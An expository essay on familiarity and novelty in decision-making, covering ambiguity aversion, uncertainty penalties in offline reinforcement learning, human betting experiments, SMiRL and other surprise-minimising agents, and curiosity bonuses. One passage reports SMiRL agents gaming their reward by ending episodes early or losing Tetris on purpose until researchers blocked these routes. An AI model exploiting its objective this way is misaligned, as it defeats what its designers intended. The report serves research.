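Suppose a known procedure succeeds 60% of the time, and the agent knows only that a new one succeeds between 40% and 90% of the time. An agent that maximises expected utility and takes the midpoint of that range, 65%, as its best estimate chooses the new procedure. A maxmin agent compares the worst cases, 60% and 40%, and keeps the known one. By the midpoint estimate, it therefore succeeds five fewer times in every hundred attempts.

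Raising the top of the range from 0.90 to 1.00 doesn't change the maxmin agent's choice, but raising the bottom from 0.40 to 0.62 makes it switch to the new procedure, even if it has never used that procedure before. So the rule doesn't favour familiarity as such, and an agent may follow it without believing that the worst will happen. Because the theorem derives the set C from the agent's choices, a wide set could mean that the agent knows little or that it is cautious about what it knows.

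Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme. It gives a weight ρ, between 0 and 1, to the best estimate and the rest to the worst case:

ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst case)

The more confident the agent is in its estimate, the higher ρ is. In the example, the new procedure scores 0.65ρ + 0.40(1 − ρ), which exceeds 0.60 when ρ is above 0.8. An agent can therefore give up its routine as its information improves, even if its best estimate stays at 0.65.

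Ellsberg expected such a rule to favour "status quo" strategies. The results of a familiar activity may vary a lot, but people often know well how they vary, while an innovation depends on events whose likelihood they have never had to estimate. An agent may therefore choose the familiar strategy even if it is very risky. Ellsberg added that confidence in this strategy can be self-deceptive, because the agent may be ignoring some dangers. For example, a procedure that has worked 20 times can still fail in a rare way that the agent has never seen.

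The strict maxmin rule goes further and can remove any reason to experiment. If the agent compares whole plans by their worst case, and thinks the new procedure could have a constant success rate of 0.40, then at that rate each use yields 0.20 fewer successes on average than the known procedure. Any plan that tries the new procedure even once therefore has a worse worst case than always using the known one. This holds however many uses remain, whereas a long horizon favours testing in bandit problems.

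### A penalty for uncertainty in learned control

Engineers often use a simpler rule for learning agents:

score = estimated value − k × uncertainty

Suppose an agent scores each action by subtracting k times the standard deviation of its estimated value from the estimate itself, where k sets how much the agent minds uncertainty. A known action has an estimated value of 0.60 with a deviation of 0.05, and a new one has an estimated value of 0.65 with a deviation of 0.20. With k = 0, the agent compares only the estimates and chooses the new action. With k = 1, the known action scores 0.55 and the new one 0.45, so the agent chooses the known action. The choice changes at k = 1/3. A negative k would turn the penalty into a bonus for uncertain options. A designer can also use this kind of penalty to limit how fast an agent acts, as in robots that slow down in unfamiliar places.

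The penalty is especially useful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions as it learns. An agent that can try an overestimated action will soon see the poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't correct the mistake this way. Choosing the action with the highest estimate also makes overestimates more likely to matter, since an action may rank first only because its estimate is too high.

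For example, suppose four actions that are rare in the data each succeed half the time, and their estimated success rates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. A fifth, common action succeeds 60% of the time, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the four rare actions' estimates averages about 0.71. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore chooses one of the worse actions about three times in four. With k = 1, that rate falls to a little over one in three, and with k = 2, to about one in ten.

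In tasks with many steps, the errors can also build up. The agent estimates the value of an action partly from its estimates for the actions that follow, so one overestimate can make a sequence of earlier actions look good.

An agent trained this way stays close to what the data cover well. The explanation may be instrumental, even though the behavior looks like ambiguity aversion, because the designer may care only about successes and use the penalty to correct biased estimates. If the estimates were already unbiased averages, like the robot's 19/22 for the rim grasp, the same penalty would lower the expected number of successes in a one-off choice. The agent may also be unfamiliar with the well-covered actions, since another robot may have collected the data.

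### People who avoid uncertainty and also look for change

The same subtraction can describe human choices. In *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) modelled the choices of 62 people, who each chose about 500 times among three blue and three red options. Each choice of a blue option won 1 Swiss franc, lost 1 franc or had no effect, while red options had the same possible outcomes with 2 francs. Occasionally, and without warning, the average payoffs of all options of one colour switched from positive to negative or from negative to positive. The chance of a switch on each trial was 1/16 for blue and 1/4 for red. Players saw only the result of the option they chose.

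In an earlier analysis of these choices, the best model subtracted each option's estimation uncertainty from its estimated value. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts reported that the evidence for avoidance held up after they allowed for players' tendency to repeat earlier choices. That tendency can look like ambiguity aversion because the options players repeat are also the ones they know best.

The 2012 paper added a second influence. When a result suggested that the options of one colour had just changed, the model gave a bonus to the other options of that colour and a penalty to the one just tried. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts call this novelty seeking, but the player may have tried these options many times before they probably changed. A model with only novelty seeking fitted 95% of the players better than the model with only avoidance. A hybrid with both fitted 82% of the players better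 than the model with only novelty seeking. So most of these people seem to have preferred options they knew well while also looking for new opportunities after a change.

Avoidance also increased earnings in simulations of the task. Across 500 runs, agents that subtracted estimation uncertainty earned more than agents that added or ignored it, and the hybrid agents earned the most. One likely reason is that knowledge went out of date quickly, especially for the red options, so exploring a poorly known option had little lasting benefit.

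Other experiments, by Frank and colleagues, had found players who chose the options they knew least about. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts suggest that caution mattered less there because possible losses were small, and that learning was worth more because the odds stayed the same. This is plausible, but the two tasks differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. (Later tasks separate novelty from estimation uncertainty more directly.)

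### When people prefer to bet on their own judgement

Outside experiments with urns and card decks, people often choose the option with the vaguer odds. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, proposed the competence hypothesis to explain this. If two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one in an area where they feel knowledgeable.

In their first experiment, 55 students answered multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They could then bet either on the answer or on a lottery with the same chance of winning. For a student who was 75% confident, the lottery was a draw from 100 numbered chips, 75 of which would win. Ambiguity aversion predicts that students will prefer the lottery at every confidence level below 100%, because its odds are exact. Students who played for money bet on their own answers 29% of the time when their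 confidence was 50% or lower, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or higher. Among unpaid students, the rate rose from 22% to 69%.

High confidence alone doesn't explain the pattern. In another experiment, 108 students predicted events such as the next Oscar winner. When they thought a prediction had less than an even chance of being right, they preferred it to a matched lottery 61% of the time if they felt they knew the subject and 36% of the time if they didn't.

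The clearest evidence against ambiguity aversion as a full explanation comes from 23 students who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. They ranked bets on their stronger subject, bets on their weaker subject and lotteries with the same chance of winning as they had estimated for the bets. With 1 as the top rank, the averages were 1.64 for the stronger subject, 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weaker subject. Ambiguity aversion can explain why students preferred the lottery to the weaker subject, but not why they preferred a bet with uncertain odds on their stronger subject to the lottery. Choosing the stronger subject would have made them win less often, 60% of the time compared with 69% for the lotteries, because they were most overconfident about what they knew best.

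Stated probabilities can be wrong, so Heath and Tversky also ran a test without them. They asked 68 students to price bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. For example, some students priced a bet that the distance from New York to San Francisco was more than 2,500 miles, and others priced a bet that it was less. One of the two statements must be true, so the fair prices of the two bets average $7.50 whatever anyone believes about the distance. On average, the students offered $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects, nearly 20% more than the $5.96 they offered for bets on unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. They valued a coin toss for the same prize at $7.

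Heath and Tversky think that credit and blame are the main reason people prefer familiar bets. An expert can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset, while people put a novice's win down to luck and a loss down to ignorance. They apply the same idea to Ellsberg's unknown urn, where the player doesn't know the mix of colours but someone else could. In a related choice, 67% of 184 people preferred guessing whether a random share would rise or fall tomorrow to guessing what it had done yesterday, without being able to check. Both guesses are equally ambiguous, but only yesterday's answer could already be known.

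They also mention a simpler possibility. People usually do better in situations they understand, and may carry that expectation over to bets where it no longer holds. People would then prefer the familiar bet because they wrongly expect to do better with it.

In three experiments, Moore and his co-authors (2010) found strong evidence that competence and ambiguity aversion affect choices independently. In one experiment, people preferred a chance-based option with clear odds to an ability-based option when the ambiguity in the ability-based option came from chance rather than from uncertainty about their own ability. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that ambiguity aversion seemed to disappear when people judged a vague option by itself instead of next to a clear one. An agent may therefore resist a new procedure more when comparing it directly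 with its routine.

### Familiar cities and companies with matched odds

In most of these experiments, people also knew something useful about the familiar subject. Soo Hong Chew and his collaborators tried to remove that advantage by using bets on odd and even numbers. Someone who has lived in Beijing for years knows its climate well, but this hardly helps them predict whether the temperature on a given day will be an odd or even number of degrees. The chance of either is about one half in both Beijing and Tokyo.

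In *Familiarity breeds investment if you have the right gene* (Chew, 2015), a correct bet on Beijing paid 11 yuan and a correct bet on Tokyo paid 13. Of the 325 people who also took part in the card-deck experiment, 39.6% chose Beijing. The rest may have liked Beijing too, but not enough to give up the chance of an extra 2 yuan.

In a preliminary draft, *Experimental Evidence of Source Preference*, Chew, Li and Sagi (2023) used the last digit of share prices in the same way. Sixty students in Jena could invest in up to three of seven companies, guessing for each whether the digit would be odd or even. A correct guess returned 2.5 times the stake for Volkswagen, Puma and Lufthansa, and 2.7 times for three companies that few students knew. An investor who cared only about payoffs would choose the three little-known companies, yet 38 of the 60 students invested in at least one of the famous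 ones.

Some students may not have noticed the difference in returns. To check, Chew and colleagues included an unfamiliar seventh company that also paid only 2.5, and 17 students invested in it. Of the 43 who avoided it, 24 still chose at least one famous company, so inattention is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't explain these choices well, because the odds are about as clear for one city or company as for another. It could still play a part if participants distrusted the temperature readings from Tokyo, so Chew and colleagues measured familiarity bias and ambiguity aversion separately. In Hong Kong, people who gave up more money to bet on the rise or fall of the local share index also gave up more to bet on its last digit, but they weren't more ambiguity-averse. Among real investors there, a preference for holding domestic shares was also correlated with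 familiarity bias but not with ambiguity aversion. Other studies cited in the draft did find a link between ambiguity aversion and holding domestic shares among American and French investors, so it remains unclear whether ambiguity aversion contributes to this preference.

Chew, Ebstein and Zhong found that a variant of a serotonin transporter gene was associated only with familiarity bias, while two other genes were associated with ambiguity aversion, and only among women. The study tested several genes in just 325 participants, so it only weakly supports treating the two attitudes as separate traits.

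A feeling of competence is harder to rule out. Heath and Tversky's main explanation fits poorly, because knowing Beijing gives no real skill at guessing odd or even, and a correct guess earns little credit. But a person can feel more at ease with a bet about a well-known place without any skill at it, and the choices alone can't separate that feeling from a liking for the place. On balance, the matched-odds bets are better evidence for a preference for familiar things than for ambiguity aversion. They are weaker evidence about routines, because participants were familiar with the city or the company, but few can have had much practice at betting on odd and even temperatures.

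### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Savage's supporters can argue that an ambiguity-averse agent counts bad possibilities twice. Its best estimate already includes the chance that the new procedure works only 40% of the time, so giving the worst case extra weight makes no sense. Ellsberg has an exasperated critic raise this objection. His imagined chooser replies that the estimate rests on very little information, and that it is sensible to prefer an action that would still do reasonably well if the estimate were wrong. The chooser would rely on the best guess when betting pennies, but wants to know how much could go wrong when the stakes are high.

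Another objection is that the usual choices are incoherent, which Heath and Tversky say the decision theorist Howard Raiffa showed in 1961. Suppose a coin toss decides which bet a player makes on the three-colour urn. Under plan A, the player bets on red after heads and on "black or yellow" after tails. Under plan B, the player bets on black after heads and on "red or yellow" after tails. Someone with the usual preferences prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet each plan wins exactly half the time, whatever the urn contains. If the ball is red, A wins only on heads and B only on tails. If it is black, the reverse is true. If it is yellow, both win only on tails.

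A defender can answer that a bet's value can change when it is combined with another bet. Yellow matters to the choice because adding it to a bet on black removes the ambiguity, while adding it to a bet on red creates some. Gilboa and Schmeidler give a similar reason for weakening the independence axiom, which they say ignores hedging. But this answer implies that the player's ranking of the same bets changes over time. The player is indifferent between the plans before the toss and prefers A's bet after it, however the coin lands.

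Ellsberg relied most on the choices people make after thinking them over. Many of the people he questioned understood that their choices conflicted with the axioms but still wanted to keep them, and he reports that Savage himself was one of these people. The choices therefore aren't just careless mistakes, but they may still be unwise, and Ellsberg didn't claim that his argument was conclusive.

Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts offer a practical defence of avoiding estimation uncertainty, since the agents that avoided it in their simulations earned more. But all of their simulated agents used the same partly random rule for choosing, and none planned ahead optimally. The result shows that avoidance can improve a simple agent's earnings in a changing world. An expected utility maximiser that knew how often the options changed and could work out the best plan would earn at least as much on average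 without disliking ambiguity.

A strict maxmin agent can do worse in the long run, although Ellsberg also saw no obvious reason to think that ambiguity aversion has this effect. If the new procedure works 90% of the time, the agent loses 30 successes in every hundred attempts and never finds out, because it never tries the procedure. Ellsberg's mixed rule avoids this as long as it gives the best estimate some weight, because a test is then worthwhile if enough later uses remain.

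## Valuing the familiar for its own sake

The bets on Beijing and on famous companies suggest that some people accept a lower return to stay with something familiar, even when it gives them no better odds. Perhaps they value familiarity for its own sake.

### Liking through repetition

The best-known evidence for such a liking comes from *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), in which the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, made-up Chinese characters and photographs of strangers, some of them as often as 25 times. On average, people gave higher ratings to the items they had seen more often, even though seeing them had brought no reward. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect.

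In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), Zajonc argued that a person can like something without first working out what it is or what it is good for. Some of his evidence came from an experiment he published with William Kunst-Wilson the same year. They flashed irregular octagons on a screen for a thousandth of a second each, then showed people pairs of octagons, one old and one new. People picked the old octagon 60% of the time when asked which they liked better, but did no better than guessing (48% correct) when asked which they had seen before. Since they couldn't tell which shapes were familiar, they are unlikely to have preferred the old ones by reasoning that those shapes had served them well.

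Later reviews confirmed the effect and found limits to it. *Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) combined 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. The effect was stronger when each showing was brief. *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya and colleagues, 2017) analysed 268 curves of how liking changes with repetition and found that liking typically rose at first, then fell as the repetitions continued.

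It is less clear that the effect reveals an intrinsic familiarity motive. Zajonc later suggested that people come to like repeated things because nothing bad happens when they appear. The liking would then be a learned sign of safety, which is close to an instrumental explanation, although a liking with a useful origin can still work as a goal of its own, as with Barto's evolved rewards. The experiments also mostly used pictures and words, so they concern familiar states and tell us little about familiar actions. The people rating the items gave nothing up for the ones they liked, and a mild liking for a face may not be enough to keep someone with a routine that works less well than the alternative.

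### Familiarity as a formula

An engineer can write a preference for the familiar directly into a robot's objective and see what behaviour follows. Oudeyer and Kaplan collected formulas that could serve as rewards in such an objective. Most reward novelty or learning, but small changes turn a reward for novelty into one for familiarity.

Some of the formulas use probabilities that the robot estimates from its own experience. If P is the estimated probability of an event and C is a constant, the novelty reward C × (1 − P) is higher for rare events. Replacing 1 − P with P gives the familiarity reward, C × P, which is higher for common events. Suppose C is 1 and the mug robot has found that a lifted mug hangs by its rim 95% of the time and by its handle 5% of the time. The novelty formula gives a reward of 0.05 for the rim and 0.95 for the handle, while the familiarity formula gives 0.95 for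 the rim and 0.05 for the handle.

Other formulas use a model, such as a neural network, that predicts what the robot will sense next. The error E is the distance between the prediction and what the robot senses. A reward of C × E favours situations that the robot predicts badly. Oudeyer and Kaplan's "predictive familiarity motivation" instead sets the reward to C / E, so halving the error doubles the reward.

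These two kinds of familiarity don't always occur together. Oudeyer and Kaplan mention a robot that watches a leaf moving in the wind and then stares at a white wall. The robot may have watched the leaf every day for a year and still be unable to predict its next movement, so C / E stays low. A white wall is easy to predict even if the robot has never seen it before, so C / E is high immediately. C / E therefore rewards predictability, which frequent encounters often produce but don't guarantee.

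Psychologists had proposed similar motives for people. Leon Festinger argued in 1957 that people try to reduce conflicts between what they believe and what they perceive, and Jerome Kagan later described reducing uncertainty as a primary human motive. Oudeyer and Kaplan report the standard criticism of both ideas, that people also do a great deal to increase their uncertainty.

### SMiRL, step by step

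Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMIRL*, built learning agents whose only reward was for reaching states similar to those they had already seen. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". Training consists of many episodes, each a single run of a game or task. The agent starts each episode with a fresh record of the states it has visited, and then repeats four steps:

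1. It takes an action and observes the next state.
2. It receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that its current model gives to that state.
3. It adds the state to its record and fits the model to the whole record again.
4. Its policy chooses the next action, using the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far.

In symbols, the reward is

r = log p_θ(next state)

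where p_θ is the model and θ stands for its parameters. This is surprise with the sign reversed, so the agent earns most when its model finds the new state likely. Maximising the total reward also pushes down an upper limit on the entropy of the agent's states, which is their average surprise. The limit is exact when the model describes the agent's states correctly.

Their version of Tetris shows how this works. The board has 4 × 10 cells, and the model gives each cell its own probability of being full, equal to the fraction of recorded states in which a block filled it. If a block has filled a cell in 2 states out of 10, finding it empty next adds log 0.8, or −0.22, to the reward, and finding it full adds log 0.2, or −1.61. An agent that keeps every cell empty 95% of the time averages about −0.20 per cell. If the cells are full half the time, the average is −0.69. The best way to keep the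 cells empty is to clear rows, which is also how to play Tetris well, although the reward has no term for clearing rows or losing.

The policy needs the model's parameters as input because the same state can earn different rewards at different times. A full bottom row is likely if the row has been full throughout the episode and surprising if it has always been empty. Adding the parameters gives the policy all the information that determines the reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. The agent can also learn to plan for changes in its own record. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states at first, but once inside, it sees much the same thing every day.

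The agent seeks typical states, even if it has not visited them often. For the robot tasks, the model describes each measurement by an average and a spread, like a bell curve. An agent that has spent half its time at position −1 and half at +1 has an average position of 0, so its model gives 0 the highest probability even if the agent has never been there. The reward also does not depend on actions, so a well-practised movement earns nothing extra if it leads to an unusual state.

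### SMiRL against agents that seek novelty

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two standard novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND. None of these agents received any reward for doing the task itself, so the comparison also included agents that did, as a reference.

SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, based on results averaged over six training runs with different random seeds. By the end of training it no longer lost, and it did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. The novelty-seeking agents got worse as they trained because they created a growing variety of block patterns instead of clearing blocks.

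The results were similar in two tasks from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, again with six seeds. Enemies throw fireballs, and the score is the damage the player takes. SMiRL learned to dodge the fireballs, since their explosions are unusual sights. The novelty-seeking agents got worse here too.

The other tasks used a simulated two-legged robot, with 12 seeds. In one, the robot starts sliding towards a cliff. In another, it stands on a small platform that moves backwards at 1 metre per second, and in a third it stands on a narrow pedestal while random forces push it and boxes fly at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three. The robot learned to brace itself at the cliff edge, jump forward on the moving platform and keep its balance on the pedestal. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the platform, which made their falls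 more varied.

These results show that a reward for familiar states alone can produce skilled behaviour. The agent doesn't seek familiar states as a means to a higher score or less damage, because its objective includes neither. Berseth and colleagues could also change what the agent sought by filling in part of its record themselves. When they started the Tetris record with a chequered board, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble that pattern, even though it was useless for the game.

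### Unfamiliar now, familiar later

An agent that values familiarity may still choose a less familiar option at some steps. In a task called HauntedHouse, enemies pursue the agent through a set of hallways. A safe room is on the far side, but the doors to it move each episode, so looking for them exposes the agent to unfamiliar states. The trained agent looked for the doors anyway. Its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower once it was safe.

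Some made-up numbers show why this can be worthwhile. Suppose the agent earns −2 per step if it stays with the enemies. Looking for the door takes 20 steps at −4 each, and every step in the safe room earns −0.5. If 100 steps remain, staying earns −200 in total and searching earns −80 − 40 = −120. If only 30 remain, staying earns −60 and searching earns −85. Searching is better when more than about 47 steps remain. As in the bandit problems, a longer horizon can favour the unfamiliar option, but here the agent gains more familiar states later instead of a higher rate of success.

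But SMiRL alone explored too little to find this plan. The agent reached the safe room only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus based on how often it had visited each location. A novelty bonus also improved the agent's walking gait on the moving platform, but it brought no further improvement on the cliff or the pedestal. The door experiment is good evidence that searching reduces surprise in the long run. Because the agent had both rewards, though, it is weaker evidence that an agent with only a familiarity motive would discover this.

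### Learning what to prefer

SMiRL erases its record at the end of each episode, but a person's liking for a place usually builds up over many visits. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built an agent whose preferences accumulate in this way. Their mechanism, Pepper, is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts to bring its observations into line with its model of the world.

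The agent first learns a model of how its environment works, and the researchers then freeze that model. Every category of state starts with a count of 1, so the agent has no initial preference among them. After each episode it adds to the count of each category it visited, and its preference for a category is that category's share of the total count. Suppose there are four categories and the agent happens to spend all 12 steps of its first episode in category A. If each step adds 1, the counts become 13, 1, 1 and 1. The preference for A rises from 0.25 to 0.81, and the preference for each of the others falls to 0.06.

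The agent then uses these preferences to plan. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a score that combines preferences with expected information gain. In the version that learns preferences over states, the score rises if a plan leads to states the agent doesn't prefer or to observations that are hard to predict, and falls if the plan is expected to improve the agent's model. In the example, the penalty for a state is the negative logarithm of the preference for it, which is 0.21 for A and 2.77 for each of the others. The agent is therefore more likely to return to A, which raises the count for A again, so a preference that began by chance in the first episode can last.

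Sajid and colleagues tested this in FrozenLake, a grid of ice, holes and goals from which they removed the usual rewards. They ran 50 episodes with each of 10 random seeds, starting the agent in a different place each time. When the map never changed, agents that learned preferences over states came to stay in a small part of the grid. When the map changed every 20 steps, their paths varied the most from one episode to the next. But when it changed at every step, they again satisfied their preferences, going directly to one of two preferred locations wherever they started. A bias towards repeating earlier actions wouldn't explain this well, because different starting points require different moves. In a further experiment, agents without the accumulated counts explored consistently, which suggests that the counts had kept them in place.

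The agents' preferences had little to do with what a designer would have wanted. Another version of Pepper learned preferences over the tiles' reward categories, treating them like any other observation. Some of these agents came to prefer the sub-goal tiles, but preferences were biased towards neutral tiles because they made up most of the map. In TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls. If they started next to a wall, they stayed there. Sajid and colleagues think this happened because preferences for the walls built up quickly, the room had few different states and the model predicted them well. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent's behaviour, as in autonomous vehicles.

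### The dark-room objection

An agent that stands in front of a grey wall behaves much as critics of surprise-avoidance theories had predicted. They argued that an agent that wants only to avoid surprise should find a dark room where nothing happens and never leave. Animals don't do this, so avoiding surprise can't be their only motive.

This objection was to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things survive by keeping their surprise low. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) sums up the idea as "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises". *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the dispute as a conversation.

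Thornton, who speaks as an information theorist, poses a dilemma. Surprise depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. If the probabilities are just the frequencies of the agent's own raw sensations, the agent's best plan is to shut out sensation by going to the dark room. If the agent may interpret its sensations in any way, the dark room is no longer a problem, but then almost any behaviour counts as avoiding surprise and the theory is true by definition.

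Friston replies that the objection confuses the entropy of sensations, which is low in a dark room, with their average surprise given the agent's model, which can be high there. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among 20 lively scenes. Each moment of darkness has a surprise of 4.6, while each lively scene has a surprise of 3.0. The animal is therefore less surprised outside the room, even though it can't predict which scene will come next. Evolution and development shape these expectations, so they differ between animals. Cave-dwelling animals live in the dark because their bodies and brains are adapted to it.

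Thornton isn't satisfied, and imagines four camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise and all see a patch of pink. One expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects texture, and wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. All four follow the same principle, so the differences between their models must explain their behaviour. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that selection will favour it. Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, accepts that selection limits the choice of models, but points out that many kinds of animal thrive in the same wood.

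Friston's reply seems right as a defence of his theory, but it gives less support to the idea that familiarity is a goal. The animal in the example leaves the dark because of what it expects, and it may have inherited those expectations without ever seeing the lively scenes. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration as an example of such an innate belief. An animal that drinks because dehydration is surprising under its model isn't seeking what it has often encountered. Its motivation isn't even intrinsic by Berlyne's criterion, because it depends on what certain signals mean for the body.

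*The Problems with Prediction* lists the question of why an agent would explore at all as a separate part of the dark-room problem. In 2020, Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the objection, arguing that the standard replies could make the theory untestable. They doubted that exploration always reduces later surprise, since people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied that an agent planning ahead minimises expected free energy, which includes a term for information gain. It will therefore leave a dark room to learn about the world, even if its predictions get worse for a while. They conceded that this might not explain rollercoasters or poetry in detail, and described the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses rather than a testable hypothesis itself.

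This second reply has limits too. Pepper's planning score included information gain, yet Pepper still settled in front of grey walls. Once an agent's model predicts the room well, a reward for learning gives the agent little reason to move. The agent may stay in the dark room because it has already finished exploring.

### Testing the objection

SMiRL offers a more direct test, because in its basic form it has no built-in expectations. It calculates probabilities only from the states it has seen in the current episode, so it is close to the agent in Thornton's dark-room argument. Berseth and colleagues accept that such an agent will do little in a stable environment, where not much changes unless the agent acts. Their claim is about unstable environments, where unexpected events keep happening whatever the agent does. In Tetris, for example, the board soon fills up if the player does nothing,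 so the player has to act to keep it familiar.

To measure stability, they compared the entropy of the states that three agents visited: SMiRL, the novelty-seeking RND, and an agent that acts at random. An environment is unstable if acting at random produces about as much variety as seeking novelty, while SMiRL can reduce that variety a lot. The table gives each trained agent's entropy minus the random agent's, averaged over three seeds. A clearly negative sum of these two differences indicates an unstable environment. The last three rows are Atari games.

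| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizDoom, DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| VizDoom, TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The sums are clearly negative in the first three rows, which are environments Berseth and colleagues chose for their tests. They report that most Atari games lack such a clear gap, so they expected SMiRL to do badly in most of them. Assault was one exception, where SMiRL hid on the left of the screen but became good at shooting ships.

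Even in unstable environments, the agents looked for easy ways to return to familiar states. In VizDoom, they learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because a new one started in a similar state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training to prevent this. In Tetris, an agent could keep its surprise low by quickly piling its pieces into a single tower and losing. The researchers therefore cleared the board after each loss but let the episode continue. The skilled play came from the familiarity reward together with rules that blocked easier ways to earn it.

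*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) compares surprise-minimising and surprise-maximising agents in the same environments, with five seeds for each. In a maze where nothing else moved, the surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still, while the surprise-maximising agent learned to reach the goal. The results were reversed in a field of randomly moving butterflies, where the surprise-minimising agent caught butterflies, because each catch removed a source of change, and the surprise-maximising agent avoided them.

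The maze is effectively a dark room, so the objection is correct for an agent whose only motive is familiarity. But standing still is a very good plan by the agent's own objective, and only an observer who wants it to reach the goal would call this a failure. The butterflies show that the same motive can keep an agent active when its surroundings change on their own.

Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two motives. Before each episode, it decides whether surprise will count as a reward or a penalty, treating the choice as a two-option bandit problem. After the episode, it scores the choice by the percentage difference, in either direction, between the entropy of its states and that of a random agent. For example, if the entropy is 50 for a random agent, 45 when the agent minimises surprise and 80 when it maximises surprise, the two choices score 10% and 60%,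 so the agent will mostly seek surprise.

This agent sought surprise in the maze and avoided it in Tetris, and it did well in both. In a large field of butterflies, it minimised surprise and caught more than half of them. But when butterflies were so dense that even a random agent caught many, it learned to avoid them, because that changed the entropy more. The agent raises or lowers entropy depending on which it can control more, which isn't always the useful choice. In simplified versions of the Atari games Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent trained on the score ended up with about the same entropy as a random one, so controlling entropy was a poor guide to playing well.

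Two earlier systems also combined these motives, alternating between them on a fixed schedule. In 2021, Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues set a surprise-minimising player against a surprise-maximising one, and in 2022 Andrew Zhao and colleagues gave a single agent a set of skills for each motive. In 2025, Kim and colleagues' self-prior agent paired familiarity with information gain.

A reward for familiarity can also help an agent pursue an ordinary goal. When Berseth and colleagues added SMiRL's familiarity reward to the rewards for walking and for surviving in DefendTheLine, the agents learned much faster and fell or died less often. The researchers' explanation is that falling and dying are bad for the task and also lead to unusual states, so the familiarity reward gives useful guidance at every step. If success required an unusual state, the same reward would pull the agent away from it.

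## Valuing the novel for its own sake

Much of the research on exploration assumes the opposite, that new things attract agents. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) collect some of the evidence in *Merits of Curiosity*. Monkeys look longer at pictures they haven't seen before, mice breathe faster when they sniff a new odour, and people have risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick works. In its strongest form, the claim is that an agent with an intrinsic novelty motive may leave a successful routine because something newer is available, even if it expects no later benefit.

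The magic trick fits this claim less well than the monkeys do. Someone who wants to know how a trick works may have watched it many times, so they are drawn to the missing explanation rather than to novelty. Researchers who build curious agents use a separate formula for each of these motives.

### Three kinds of bonus

Designers make an agent curious by adding a bonus to its ordinary reward. Three kinds are common:

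- A count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has met a state or carried out an action. One version pays 1/√n on the nth encounter.
- A prediction-error bonus is Oudeyer and Kaplan's reward C × E, which grows with the agent's prediction error.
- An information-gain bonus measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the beliefs stay the same and grows as the new beliefs move away from the old ones.

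Suppose the mug robot starts with a uniform belief about a new grasp and records a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Its prediction error is the difference between the result and its estimate. The table compares a reliable grasp, which always works, with an erratic one, which works at random half the time. For the erratic grasp, half of the attempts before the one shown succeeded.

| Attempt | Count bonus, either grasp | Prediction error, reliable | Prediction error, erratic | Information gain, reliable | Information gain, erratic |
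|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The three bonuses have different scales, so only their rates of decline are comparable. All three shrink as the agent repeats the reliable grasp. The information gain shrinks fastest, because the nth success in a row adds only ln((n + 1)/n) − 1/(n + 1).

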